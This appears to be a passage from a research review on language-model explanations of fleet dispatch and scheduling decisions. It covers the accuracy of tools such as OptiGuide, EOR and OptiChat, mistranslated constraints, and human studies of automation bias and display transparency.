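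### How often the answers were right

Microsoft built OptiGuide for planners who oversee which servers go to which data centres and when. These planners have much longer deadlines than dispatchers. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* on five problems, including assigning workers and planning a route through a list of stops. GPT-4 passed 93% of the tests when the sample questions were of the same type as the test question. When they were of other types, it passed 84% with ten samples and 66% with one. Wrong answers are therefore most likely on types of question that nobody anticipated when choosing the samples.

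By 2025, Microsoft's planners were using the technology daily. Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* that it is around 90% accurate and takes a few minutes to respond. It covers only the most common what-if questions, and the screen shows planners which types it supports.

Explainable Operations Research (EOR) handles more complicated changes, such as deleting or combining constraints. One part of the software writes the new code and another checks it for faults before it runs. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, tested it on 30 problems from fields such as logistics and finance, with ten questions about each. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo:

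| Method | Correct with no sample question | Correct with one sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo without a special framework | 63% | 88% |
| OptiGuide | 30% | 69% |
| EOR | 88% | 95% |

OptiGuide did worse than the plain language model, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Its developers designed it for simpler changes and usually gave it several samples, and EOR's developers wrote the test questions. Optimisation experts also scored the explanations that accompanied correct results. For explanations produced with one sample, they gave EOR 9.35 out of 10 and OptiGuide 6.05. The experts already knew how to read a constraint, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a dispatcher would understand the text.

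*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the question an operator is most likely to ask, because it reports results for "why not" questions separately. Its 172 test questions covered 24 optimisation models from fields such as manufacturing, refining and transport.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-4.1 correct | o3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is there no valid plan? | How much more capacity do we need? | 89.7% | 89.7% |
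| What is in the plan? | Which aircraft fly this route? | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| How sensitive is the result? | How would a small drop in orders affect profit? | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| What if? | Can we meet demand if the emissions limit falls by 10%? | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Why not? | Why not build a boiler or a furnace? | 62.2% | 78.4% |

GPT-4.1 took about 18 seconds to answer a "why not" question. o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, took about 54 seconds. Chirgwin's mine operators might be able to wait that long, but more than one in five answers would be wrong.

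"Why not" questions are harder because the user can propose anything, so the language model has to write new code. For the other types, it usually just chooses a ready-made function and fills in the inputs. When Chen and colleagues removed those functions, GPT-4.1 answered none of the questions about missing plans or sensitivity correctly. All these language models are more than a year old, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

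The solver can find conflicts quickly. For project schedules with 30 to 90 activities, LLMxMIP took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to calculate the original schedule. More than three-quarters of the conflicts took less than a minute to find.

Explaining a conflict in words was less reliable. Given a plain list of the conflicting requirements, GPT-4o mentioned 64% of them for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the list also showed which requirements were linked, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. With the links shown, the explanations for project schedules averaged 107 words, about half a minute's reading. Understanding them would take nearly 16 years of formal education, according to a standard readability formula, compared with almost 21 years for the degree plan explanations.

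### A wrong constraint that still runs

Suppose the operator asks what would happen if a vehicle had to reach job A within 5 minutes. The correct constraint is that A waits at most 5 minutes, which sends vehicle 1 to A and raises the total from 23 to 27. If the language model writes "at least 5" instead, the current plan already satisfies the constraint, because vehicle 2 takes 6 minutes. The solver then returns the same plan, and the operator reads that a five-minute limit would not raise the total. Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* that people who translate business rules by hand can also reverse a constraint.

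Li, Mellou and colleagues saw cases where the code ran smoothly but was completely wrong, which is harder to notice than a crash. In the OptiChat tests, o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 overall, but 65% of its errors were logic errors, in which the code did not express what the user meant, compared with 22% of GPT-4.1's. By these figures, logic errors were roughly twice as common in o3's answers, so a better language model may make fewer mistakes but leave more that are hard to notice.

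A wrong constraint can still produce the expected total. Chen and colleagues found rare cases of this, so they checked the passing answers by hand. In the two-vehicle example, a constraint that only bars vehicle 2 from A also gives 27, because only vehicle 1 is left to go there. If a third vehicle were close to A, it could go instead under the same constraint, and the result would no longer answer the question about vehicle 1.

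Some questions have more than one correct translation. A Microsoft planner might ask to receive a shipment "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline. The solver can answer any of these accurately, and the planner may not realise which one it has answered.

Mistranslation is more dangerous when the language model also passes on commands. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a test of spoken-style requests to a single driverless car. The language model classified 32 of 33 requests correctly but mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for a more comfortable ride.

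### A fluent reason that is not the real one

Even when the constraint is correct, the explanation can go beyond what the solver found. In a sample answer from EOR, an airline limits itself to 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another, and the explanation correctly reports that costs rise from $200,000 to $215,000. The explanation then gives maintenance and cost as possible reasons for the limits, although the question mentioned neither. It also rates the effect at about 8 out of 10 with no clear basis, citing a score of 100 that measures how much the mathematical model changed. That score is a poor guide to the effect on a fleet. In the two-vehicle example, adding just one constraint raises the total by 17%.

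A true explanation can also mislead if it leaves out a reason. Suppose a site bars robots from a delivery if they have less than 30% charge or no permit for the lift, and both rules exclude Robot 4. An explanation that mentions only the battery is true, but Robot 4 still can't take the job after the operator charges it.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured this problem in a related task, explaining why a set of rules had denied a request. The rules covered, for example, access to computer systems and eligibility for public housing. The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models by whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. When a denial had several reasons and the explanation gave at least one of them in full, changing the cited facts would still have left the person denied in 37% of cases. Checking whether the stated reasons were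 true did no better than chance at finding these failures.

The strongest current models did much better, and their explanations could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of denials that had several reasons. But even models that reasoned before answering often failed when a denial had four or more separate reasons. The same difficulty could arise with fleet managers that filter vehicles before optimising, as DiDi's does, because a vehicle may fail several filters at once.

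In some simulated ride-hailing systems, the language model is itself the dispatcher. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such a model explains its decision by the same process that produced it, with no separate information about how it reached the decision. The explanation may still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what the models will do in other cases, although its tests did not concern dispatch. It also describes two ways these explanations fail, which are citing a factor that had no influence and leaving out one that did. A dispatcher might, for example, cite a vehicle's battery when it made no difference, or omit a customer's priority when that determined the decision.

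### What researchers have measured for fleets

Most of the evidence on fleets comes from offline tests and simulations. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 reports on road transport and public transit, from a search that ran to the end of August 2026.

| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Design only | 3 |
| Working example without a measured comparison | 26 |
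| Measured test offline or in simulation | 97 |
| Limited live trial | 1 |
| Documented routine operation | 0 |

The live trial used a language model to set traffic signals under expert supervision. For freight planning, dispatch and routing, the survey classifies the benefits to dispatch as untested. Microsoft's tool is in routine use, but it plans server shipments, which the survey does not cover.

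Some of the clearest results come from tests in which language models answer questions by querying a database. A system that checks its queries answered 80% of 50 traffic questions perfectly, compared with 44% for GPT-4 Turbo. On 100 questions about fixed transit timetables, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% when it was given examples and error messages. A dispatcher could use such a tool to find out where a van is or which jobs are late, but these tests did not use live vehicle positions. They also measured whether the answers were right, not whether they improved dispatching.

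Three papers from October and November 2026 do not change the survey's finding on dispatch. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested degree plans and project schedules, and Arunkumar V tested denied requests. Han, Quan and colleagues surveyed drone fleets in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) and listed giving operators explanations as one of the roles a language model could have. They stress that specialised software must still guarantee that a plan is physically possible.

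Research on vehicle routing has focused on making plans. Xiu and colleagues sorted more than 60 studies by whether the language model writes the mathematical problem, designs the search method or routes, or coordinates other tools. A program that explains dispatch decisions could reuse the methods that translate plain language into constraints, but testing whether a program produces good routes does not show whether it can explain them.

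*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) reports a median of 3.6 seconds to work out how a robot system should handle a plain-language request. An explanation would also need at least one solver run and time to write the answer.

### Checking the answers

The simplest check is to show the operator the altered constraint. EOR already describes the constraints it adds, but the language model writes both the description and the code, so the description could match the operator's request even if the code does not. A fixed template that turns the code into words would be safer. In the earlier example it would display "Job A must wait at least 5 minutes", and the operator would see the mistake at once.

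Developers can also limit what the language model has to write by supplying ready-made functions. OptiChat's functions raised o3's accuracy on questions about missing plans from 33% to 90%, but on "what if" questions o3 was 92% accurate without them and 87% with them. For ambiguous requests, Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest training users to ask more precise questions or having the software ask for clarification, both of which take more of the operator's time.

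Software can test a stated reason by changing the relevant value in a copy of the data and running the fleet manager again. If the explanation says robot 4 was passed over because of its low charge, the software sets the charge to full. If robot 4 still doesn't get the job, the reason was wrong or incomplete. Arunkumar V recommends judging explanations by whether acting on them works, and found that a strong language model could also judge this fairly well when asked the right question. Rerunning the fleet manager, where possible, is more dependable, but each reason tested takes another run. If a language model makes the dispatch decisions itself, each test may need several runs because the model can give different answers to the same input.

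### Less expert labour, more checking

Of the costs of explaining dispatch decisions, expert labour is the most likely to fall. Before OptiGuide, a single what-if question at Microsoft took more than three operators to coordinate the investigation and an on-call engineer to inspect the plan. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the tool has saved planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating shipment plans. This is less than answering a question in minutes instead of days would suggest, perhaps because the tool does not cover the less common questions.

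Both systems still require skilled work. For LLMxMIP, an expert has to define how each type of question becomes a constraint and write a plain-language template for each type of requirement. OptiGuide needs sample questions with correct code, and its developers warn that some of the supporting software takes considerable engineering effort. A company that often changes its dispatch rules would have to keep all of this up to date.

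Checking the model's answers may use up part of the time they save. If operators ask 50 questions a day and 90% of the answers are right, five are wrong, but nobody knows which. Checking all 50 at two minutes each would take an hour and forty minutes. If the operators do the checking, the work also moves from an engineer's office to the control room, where people have less attention to spare. Skipping the checks saves time but increases the risk of automation bias.

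A company can avoid much of this checking by using fixed forms for everyday questions. An operator who selects vehicle 1 and job A on a screen can get the comparison of 27 with 23 without a language model. The language model is most useful for unusual questions, but it is also most likely to mistranslate them.

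## Experiments in which people review a plan before it runs

Explanations are easiest to test on people when a supervisor reviews a plan before any vehicle moves, because nothing on the screen is changing and researchers can plant a mistake and see who finds it. So far, people have done best at finding and fixing particular mistakes, and much worse at judging whether a whole plan is correct. Only a few of these experiments involve vehicles or robots. The others concern office desks, technicians' jobs, or people dividing up chores.

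### How long an expert takes to explain one decision

To find out how much effort it takes people to write explanations, Pozanco and colleagues interviewed ten managers and assistants at J.P. Morgan who had used the bank's desk-scheduling tool. On average, they rated their familiarity with the tool at 4.9 out of 5. Each participant saw a full week's schedule with everybody's requests, first for a team of 8 and then for a team of 20. For each team, they typed an explanation for one employee whose request the tool had refused.

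| | Team of 8 | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time by hand | 195.9 seconds | 186.3 seconds |
| Time with EXPRES | well under 1 second | 0.8 seconds |
| Difficulty for the writers (5 = very difficult) | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Six of the ten were faster on the larger team, probably because they had practised on the smaller one. The average across both cases was 191 seconds per explanation, so an expert who did nothing else could write about 19 an hour. If operators asked 50 questions a day, writing the explanations would take about two hours and 40 minutes.

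None of the 20 explanations passed the researchers' tests, which were the same rules EXPRES follows. An explanation had to account for every desk and could not cite any request that ranked below the refused one. Some writers gave a single general reason, such as too many people wanting the same day. One wrote that Edith had not listed Thursday as a preferred day, although she had.

The tests were strict, though, and they favoured the software, because nobody had told the ten writers to account for every desk. One writer accounted for four of the five. Others correctly pointed out that Edith already had her maximum of two office days, which the software's explanation left out. The scheduler could still have moved one of her days to Thursday if a desk had been free, but Edith might well have wanted to know about the limit.

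### Explanations people like

Pozanco and colleagues then asked 28 other employees, who had received schedules from the tool but had not made any, which explanations they found most satisfying. For each of the two cases, they saw six explanations in random order, three from EXPRES and three by the human writers, and picked their favourite three. The software's explanations received 55 of the 84 votes in the first case and 51 in the second, where an even split would have been 42. The explanation EXPRES ranked best was also the most popular in both cases, with votes from 22 of the 28 people in the first and 23 in the second.

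These employees could not tell whether an explanation was true, because they saw only the requests and schedule of the person who had been refused and could not check the software's statements about the other desks. They may also have reacted to the writing, since the software's sentences came from a tidy template and the human ones kept their typing errors. Even so, the vaguest human explanation, that too many people had asked for Thursday, got 17 votes and beat one of the software's three explanations. In the second case, a similar sentence also beat one of the software's explanations.

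A preference of this kind is weak evidence that an explanation works. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that act on explicit goals, separates preference from effectiveness because people may prefer less effective explanations. It cites an experiment on autonomous vehicles in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. They did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

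The human study by Zahedi and colleagues shows that being convinced and understanding do not always go together. Thirty-eight students imagined sharing out the work for a restaurant meal and for a class project. If they thought the software's allocation was unfair, they chose an alternative and rated three explanations of why that alternative would not work. One was only an assertion that the other teammates would refuse and that the result might be no better. Another was a list of every teammate's costs for every possible allocation. The third was the software's own tree of offers and refusals.

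| Average rating out of 5 | Bare assertion | All the costs | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal: understandable | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Meal: convincing | 2.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Class project: understandable | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Class project: convincing | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

For the class project, which had five tasks instead of three, students found the tree the hardest explanation to understand and the most convincing. An operator who reacted the same way to a dispatch explanation would stop objecting without understanding it. That is harmless when the plan is sound, and every plan in the study was sound by the researchers' definition. The study did not test whether people shown a tree would also accept a bad plan.

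The ratings also come from very few people. About 84% of the students accepted the meal allocation and 86% accepted the project allocation, so only roughly six and five students, respectively, objected and gave ratings. In a separate test, 40 graduate students considered how to divide the work on a research paper, and 45% objected. They saw only the tree and found it understandable but only moderately convincing. So the share of people who want an explanation can vary widely between tasks, even when the same method makes the allocation.

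One rating study, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), concerns vehicle dispatch for paratransit, a door-to-door service for people who cannot easily use ordinary public transport. The planner is a search program that simulates many possible futures before it assigns a passenger to a vehicle. A user can ask the software why a passenger did not get a closer vehicle, and might learn that the closer one would make four other stops first and arrive about 23 minutes late.

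In five scenarios, eighty-two people compared such written explanations with a map and with a drawing of the program's search. On average, they rated the written explanations as more understandable, satisfying and complete, and as more helpful for judging the planner's reliability. The lead over the map grew in the later scenarios, which had more vehicles, though this may be partly because people were getting used to the explanations.

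The comparison favored the written explanations because they answered a specific question and the map did not. About 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of the search method, which dispatchers generally do not, but participants who knew nothing about it also liked the explanations. Nobody had to accept, reject or change an assignment, so the ratings do not show whether the explanations would have improved dispatching.

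### Repairing a schedule

The Terranova study provides more useful evidence about decisions because its participants had to produce a better schedule. Leigh and colleagues gave 28 of the company's employees technician schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule, such as by sending someone without the right skills. Each participant had one set of seven questions to answer by hand and another to answer with the tool. Two groups did the whole first set by hand before they saw the tool, and the other two alternated between working by hand and using the tool.

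| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54% | 74% |
| Median time per question | 368 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Average time per question | 527.5 seconds | 135.8 seconds |

The medians differ by almost five minutes. A coordinator who made ten such changes in a shift could save about 50 minutes, if the work were as hard as the test questions. But about a quarter of the answers people gave with the tool were still wrong.

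This gain cannot be attributed to the explanations alone, because the tool also listed changes that would improve the schedule, and participants could just pick one. It also drew diagrams of travel and working time and recalculated the costs. Leigh and colleagues had no comparison group that got the same suggestions and diagrams without the reasons, so their result applies to the tool as a whole.

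The scoring also favored the tool, because a schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, and people who used the tool could see its suggestions while they worked. Practice may have added slightly to the tool's advantage, because no group finished its questions with the tool before starting those by hand. The statistical test treats the 608 answers as independent although they came from only 28 people, which makes the difference in accuracy look more certain than it is. Some participants also skipped questions or gave up. In the group that fared worst, only about half finished the session, which took almost two and a half hours on average.

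Participants sometimes relied on the tool too much. For one question about working time, it recommended a schedule that was not the best possible, and every answer matched its recommendation. This resembles automation bias, although people had little reason to suspect that a better schedule existed. On another question, many tool users chose the right schedule but misunderstood how much travel it involved. They gave a distance of 13 instead of 26 because they forgot the return journey, even though the tool displayed the correct figure.

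A newer experiment gave participants the same help and varied only how they received it. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 members of the public to plan a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short for all 19 possible goals, which included shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring combination they could. The software could tell them which goals conflicted but had no information about the points.

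One group chose questions from a fixed list and read template answers. The other could type any question to a language model, which passed it to the same software and put the result into words.

| | Fixed questions and templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
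| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model halved the number of questions, and people rated its help significantly higher. But the difference in scores could easily have been due to chance, and the time hardly changed. A dispatcher might therefore enjoy using such a system more without making better plans.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The answers may have helped, or more engaged people may have both asked more and planned better. The group with fixed questions showed no such pattern. Both groups received explanations, so the trial cannot show how much the explanations added to the scores.

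People in an earlier pilot had struggled to think of any questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had the language model suggest some, and 62% of the questions that group asked came from these suggestions. For a fleet, suggesting questions could matter more than the wording of the answers, because an operator who cannot tell which part of a plan looks wrong does not know what to ask about.

### Finding a mistake and judging the whole plan

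The human trial of *CE-MRS* comes closest to the job of a fleet supervisor who has to approve a plan. Its 22 participants reviewed plans for a simulated team of robots. The researchers had put errors in the plans, such as the ambulance's impossible speed. Participants proposed different allocations, read the comparisons and tried to correct the errors.

Participants resolved 62.7% of the planted errors with the *CE-MRS* explanations, compared with 29.5% with a rival method of explanation. Some of this gap may be because the rival method returned only an error message for some foils (alternative plans). The result is still the strongest evidence here that an explanation can help people correct a robot plan, because the explanations helped them find the wrong inputs instead of giving them a finished repair.

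Participants' final judgements about whether the plan was correct were much worse. Only 18.2% and 22.7% were right, compared with about half for a coin toss. The two percentages match 4 and 5 people out of 22, so the difference between them means very little. The paper's participant counts are also inconsistent, so it is unclear how many people are behind each result.

Someone can be fairly good at finding errors in a plan but bad at judging the plan as a whole. Suppose a plan contains three errors, and a reviewer has a 62.7% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all three is 0.627³, or about 25%. If the reviewer approves the plan after finding no more errors, that approval will be wrong about three times out of four, even though the reviewer fixes most errors. The number of errors here is hypothetical, and the calculation is too simple to explain the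 results fully. At a rate of 29.5%, it would predict success in only about 3% of cases.

A contrastive explanation also covers only what the operator asks about. Asking about the ambulance brings up its wrong speed, but an operator who asks about another robot may never see it. After a few sensible answers, the operator may begin to trust the parts of the plan that those answers didn't cover.

Checking every assignment separately may not be enough either. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) records three plans that assigned an extra robot to a pickup another robot already had. Each assignment was valid on its own, so the mistake was visible only when the two were compared. The software caught the conflict and removed the extra robot, but a supervisor who asked about each robot separately could have got two reasonable answers and missed the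 conflict.

One of Terranova's questions asked participants to choose the best of three complete schedules, a task closer to judging a plan than to repairing one. The tool improved accuracy on most of the questions, but not on this one. Leigh and colleagues were unsure why, since the answer was fairly easy to see from the three schedules. They thought downloading and comparing several schedules might have confused people.

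Ship's officers had similar doubts about whether they knew enough to approve a decision. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for software that steers a single ship clear of others. Four experienced officers each accepted or declined the software's proposed manoeuvre in four situations. The screen compared the manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, the software picked the objective on which its manoeuvre had the largest advantage, such as distance from another vessel.

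The officers found that the comparisons helped them understand the software's aims, especially with several vessels nearby. But they were unsure whether the information was enough to decide, and they reported a higher workload. Their doubt was reasonable, because the software added up seven kinds of cost and each comparison mentioned only one, always in favour of the software's choice. The researchers had also picked the alternatives, so an officer with a different manoeuvre in mind got no explanation about it. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request or only in complicated situations. The study involved only four people and one ship, so it is more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring effects.

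It would make sense, then, to divide the work of approving a plan between software and the supervisor. Software can check the whole plan for double bookings, missing skills and impossible speeds, and list the inputs that look unusual. The supervisor can concentrate on what isn't in the software's data, such as a road that closed this morning. Some questions also cover more of the plan than others. Fouilhé and colleagues' system often suggested asking whether any other goal could be added without giving one up, and the software then checked all the remaining goals. Similarly, a dispatcher could ask whether any waiting job would fit into the plan without delaying another.

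### From desks and technicians to vehicles

The desk study is most useful for fleets as an estimate of expert time, though three minutes is probably too low for a vehicle decision. The J.P. Morgan managers had all the requests and the finished schedule in front of them, and the requests had a fixed order of importance. A dispatcher would first have to find out where the vehicles were and what data the software had at the time. If the fleet manager adds up weighted costs, as in the two-vehicle example, the dispatcher would also have to work out the best plan that included the alternative.

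The preference votes apply less well to fleet dispatch, because an employee who wants to know why there was no desk on Thursday needs a reason that seems fair, while an operator needs to know whether to change the plan.

The Terranova study is closer to fleet work, because the technicians travel and their schedules change during the day. The speed-up could therefore be similar for a delivery fleet planned in the morning. The 71-second figure is harder to apply to fleets, because participants worked on one schedule at a time and nothing changed while they were thinking.

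Whether an explainer saves expert labour depends on how many questions it answers in an expert's place. Suppose engineers spend 100 hours a year building one and keeping it up to date. At 19 explanations an hour, an expert could answer about 1,900 questions in that time, or roughly five a day. A hospital with two disputed deliveries a week would therefore save very little of its experts' time. If each vehicle question took an expert half an hour instead of three minutes, 100 hours would cover only 200 questions, and the explainer would save as much time as it took to build and maintain at about four questions a week.

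## Experiments in which people supervise a moving fleet

In experiments that resemble supervising a moving fleet, explanations have mostly helped people accept good advice and have been much less reliable at helping them catch bad advice. Participants watched recordings, ran simulations or chose between two vehicles, so the results apply only loosely to a working control room.

### Watching drones on a search

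*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested explanations of what small drones do as they search for people in emergencies. The drones decide for themselves when to fly lower in mist, follow a person or avoid a no-fly zone. Explanations appear automatically on the operator's map because the researchers thought operators would not have time to ask for them. They cover what a drone is doing and why, but not why one job came before another, so the study is related to dispatch explanations but does not test them directly.

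In a first trial with 26 students, messages piled up when several events happened at once, and 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then put a short label beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response, such as mist and flying lower. A larger box with details and camera images now appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set level.

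In the main test, 78 crowd workers without drone experience watched one of five videos, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers froze each video after an explanation appeared and asked the viewers what was happening.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly detected a person while another wrongly reported mist. With short labels, 64% of the crowd workers noticed both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed boxes. Only a quarter of those shown the detailed boxes noticed that one drone had switched from searching to tracking.

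This result weakly favours short explanations. The videos averaged about 16 viewers each, so the gap between 64% and 48% is two or three people and could easily be due to chance. Also, one of the two events had not happened, so the measure shows whether people took in the messages but not whether they judged them correctly.

The researchers also asked viewers multiple-choice questions about the state of the mission and had them rate their workload on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means a heavier workload.

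| Video | Mission state reported correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One event, drone wrong | 23% | 66.0 |
| One event, drone right | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, short explanations | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| Two events, one drone wrong, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two events, both drones right | 49% | 74.0 |

The viewers who understood least also reported the lowest workload. They saw a drone track an object that it had mistaken for a person, and most of them seem to have believed the object was a person. Accepting a false report takes little effort, so a low workload score is poor evidence that an explanation works. Workload scores were almost the same for short and detailed explanations, even though people seemed to learn less from the detailed ones.

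Experience did little to prevent mistakes. Five of the seven experts accepted the false detection of a person. In the two-event video with short labels, all seven confirmed that the real person was there, but only two noticed that the other drone's response was wrong.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because every video contained explanations. It does show that people tended to believe the drones, and one likely reason is that they had to divide their attention. When there was only one event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at the drone's camera feed to check it, or said they wanted to. When there were two, only about 20% reported looking at both feeds. One person saw the mist report but left it unchecked to make sure that two drones would not collide, which was a sensible priority.

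Requests for help worked better. In one video, a blinking icon appeared when a drone needed someone to take manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed the problem and said they would have taken over, but the videos were recordings, so they could not actually do it. The study also never showed more than two events at once, and the researchers recruited the experts from their own contacts.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

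More evidence comes from research on agent transparency, the design of displays that show people what the software plans, why, and what it expects to happen. Some displays also show how uncertain the software is. Many experiments add this information in levels, first the plan, then the reasons, and finally the expected results and uncertainty.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which people defended a military base using land, air and sea vehicles. Software proposed plans, and participants had to choose the best one. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), more transparency led to better decisions in both experiments without slowing participants down or adding to their workload.

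In the 2024 study, 131 students did a similar task. In each of 200 missions, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The three factors were weighted, for example at 80%, 10% and 10%, and map conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the software's recommendation, which was right in 75% of missions. This task is much closer to the two-vehicle dispatch example than the drone videos are, although the students had no other vehicles to watch.

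All the students used two displays, for 100 missions each. The simpler one showed how much each factor mattered. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar charts of the conditions the software had taken into account. If the software had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

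With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the correct recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported a slightly lower workload. They also trusted the software more, but they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

How much this helps a fleet depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the fuller display raises the share of correct recommendations that people accept by 5 percentage points. Since 75 of every 100 recommendations are right, people would make about four more correct decisions over 100 missions. That is an improvement if the software only gives advice. But if it carries out its plan unless someone objects, those four missions would have gone well without an operator. The operator's main job is then to catch the 25 wrong recommendations, and the fuller display did not help with that.

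Other experiments have had both better and worse results. The 2024 study cites one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which people given greater transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. In some earlier experiments, people with greater transparency became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones.

About half of the students in the 2024 study also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. When the software was only somewhat confident, the students took longer to decide and rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice. The benefit of rejecting wrong advice and the harm of rejecting right advice roughly cancelled out, so these students did no better overall than those who saw no labels. The researchers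 had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to study the fuller display more closely, but they found no sign that it did.

Labels like these are more useful the more sharply they separate good advice from bad. In an earlier experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, without checking anything. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, always rejecting it leads to more mistakes than always accepting it.

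### Why the experiments disagree

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and grouped them by what the participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Main result of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the software's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions, with no measured change in workload |
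| Supervise the system and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with a lower workload |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern |

The review covers work up to the start of 2021. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites both it and a later review by Sargent and colleagues (2023) as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without taking more time or adding to workload. Results differed widely between experiments, though. Among those in which people responded to proposals, transparency slowed responses in one, sped them up in two and made no difference to speed in another.

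The type of task explains some of this. Someone who has to accept or reject a proposal can use the reasons immediately, but someone who only watches may have no decision to apply them to. Only one of the six watching experiments measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. Fleet operators often do both tasks, watching for long periods and then having to make a decision.

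Where the information appears also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments on a related task, with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In the first two, the information about automatic equipment included indicators next to the components on the normal displays, and operators responded faster and reported a lower workload. In the third, software ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on separate displays. Operators noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The type of automation had changed along with the displays, so either could be the cause, but van de Merwe and colleagues think the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. Some of the drone viewers similarly lost track of events as they looked back and forth between the map and the camera feeds.

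Another difficulty is that the most transparent display in all 17 experiments also showed the most information. If performance drops when a display adds uncertainty, the cause could be the uncertainty itself or the extra clutter. In one experiment with a single robot, people reported a higher workload with the more transparent display, which the researchers attributed to the extra text.

In one experiment on drone missions, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers tested what people knew, but not when people rated their own awareness. The test is the better guide for a fleet, because an operator can feel well informed and still be wrong about where a vehicle is going.

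Most participants were also not professionals. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other members of the public, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, a later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, used 34 nautical navigators, who had to interpret information from software that prevents collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and task performance but not workload. Jose and colleagues' four ship's officers reported a higher workload, but van de Merwe's finding is stronger evidence because it comes from a larger group. Both studies, however, concern ships avoiding collisions rather than one person supervising many vehicles.

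### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory that accounts for some of these differences. The paper defines overreliance as agreeing with software when the software is wrong, and argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a correct answer. If reading and checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, many people will do neither and accept the software's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task.

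Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. Simulated software suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

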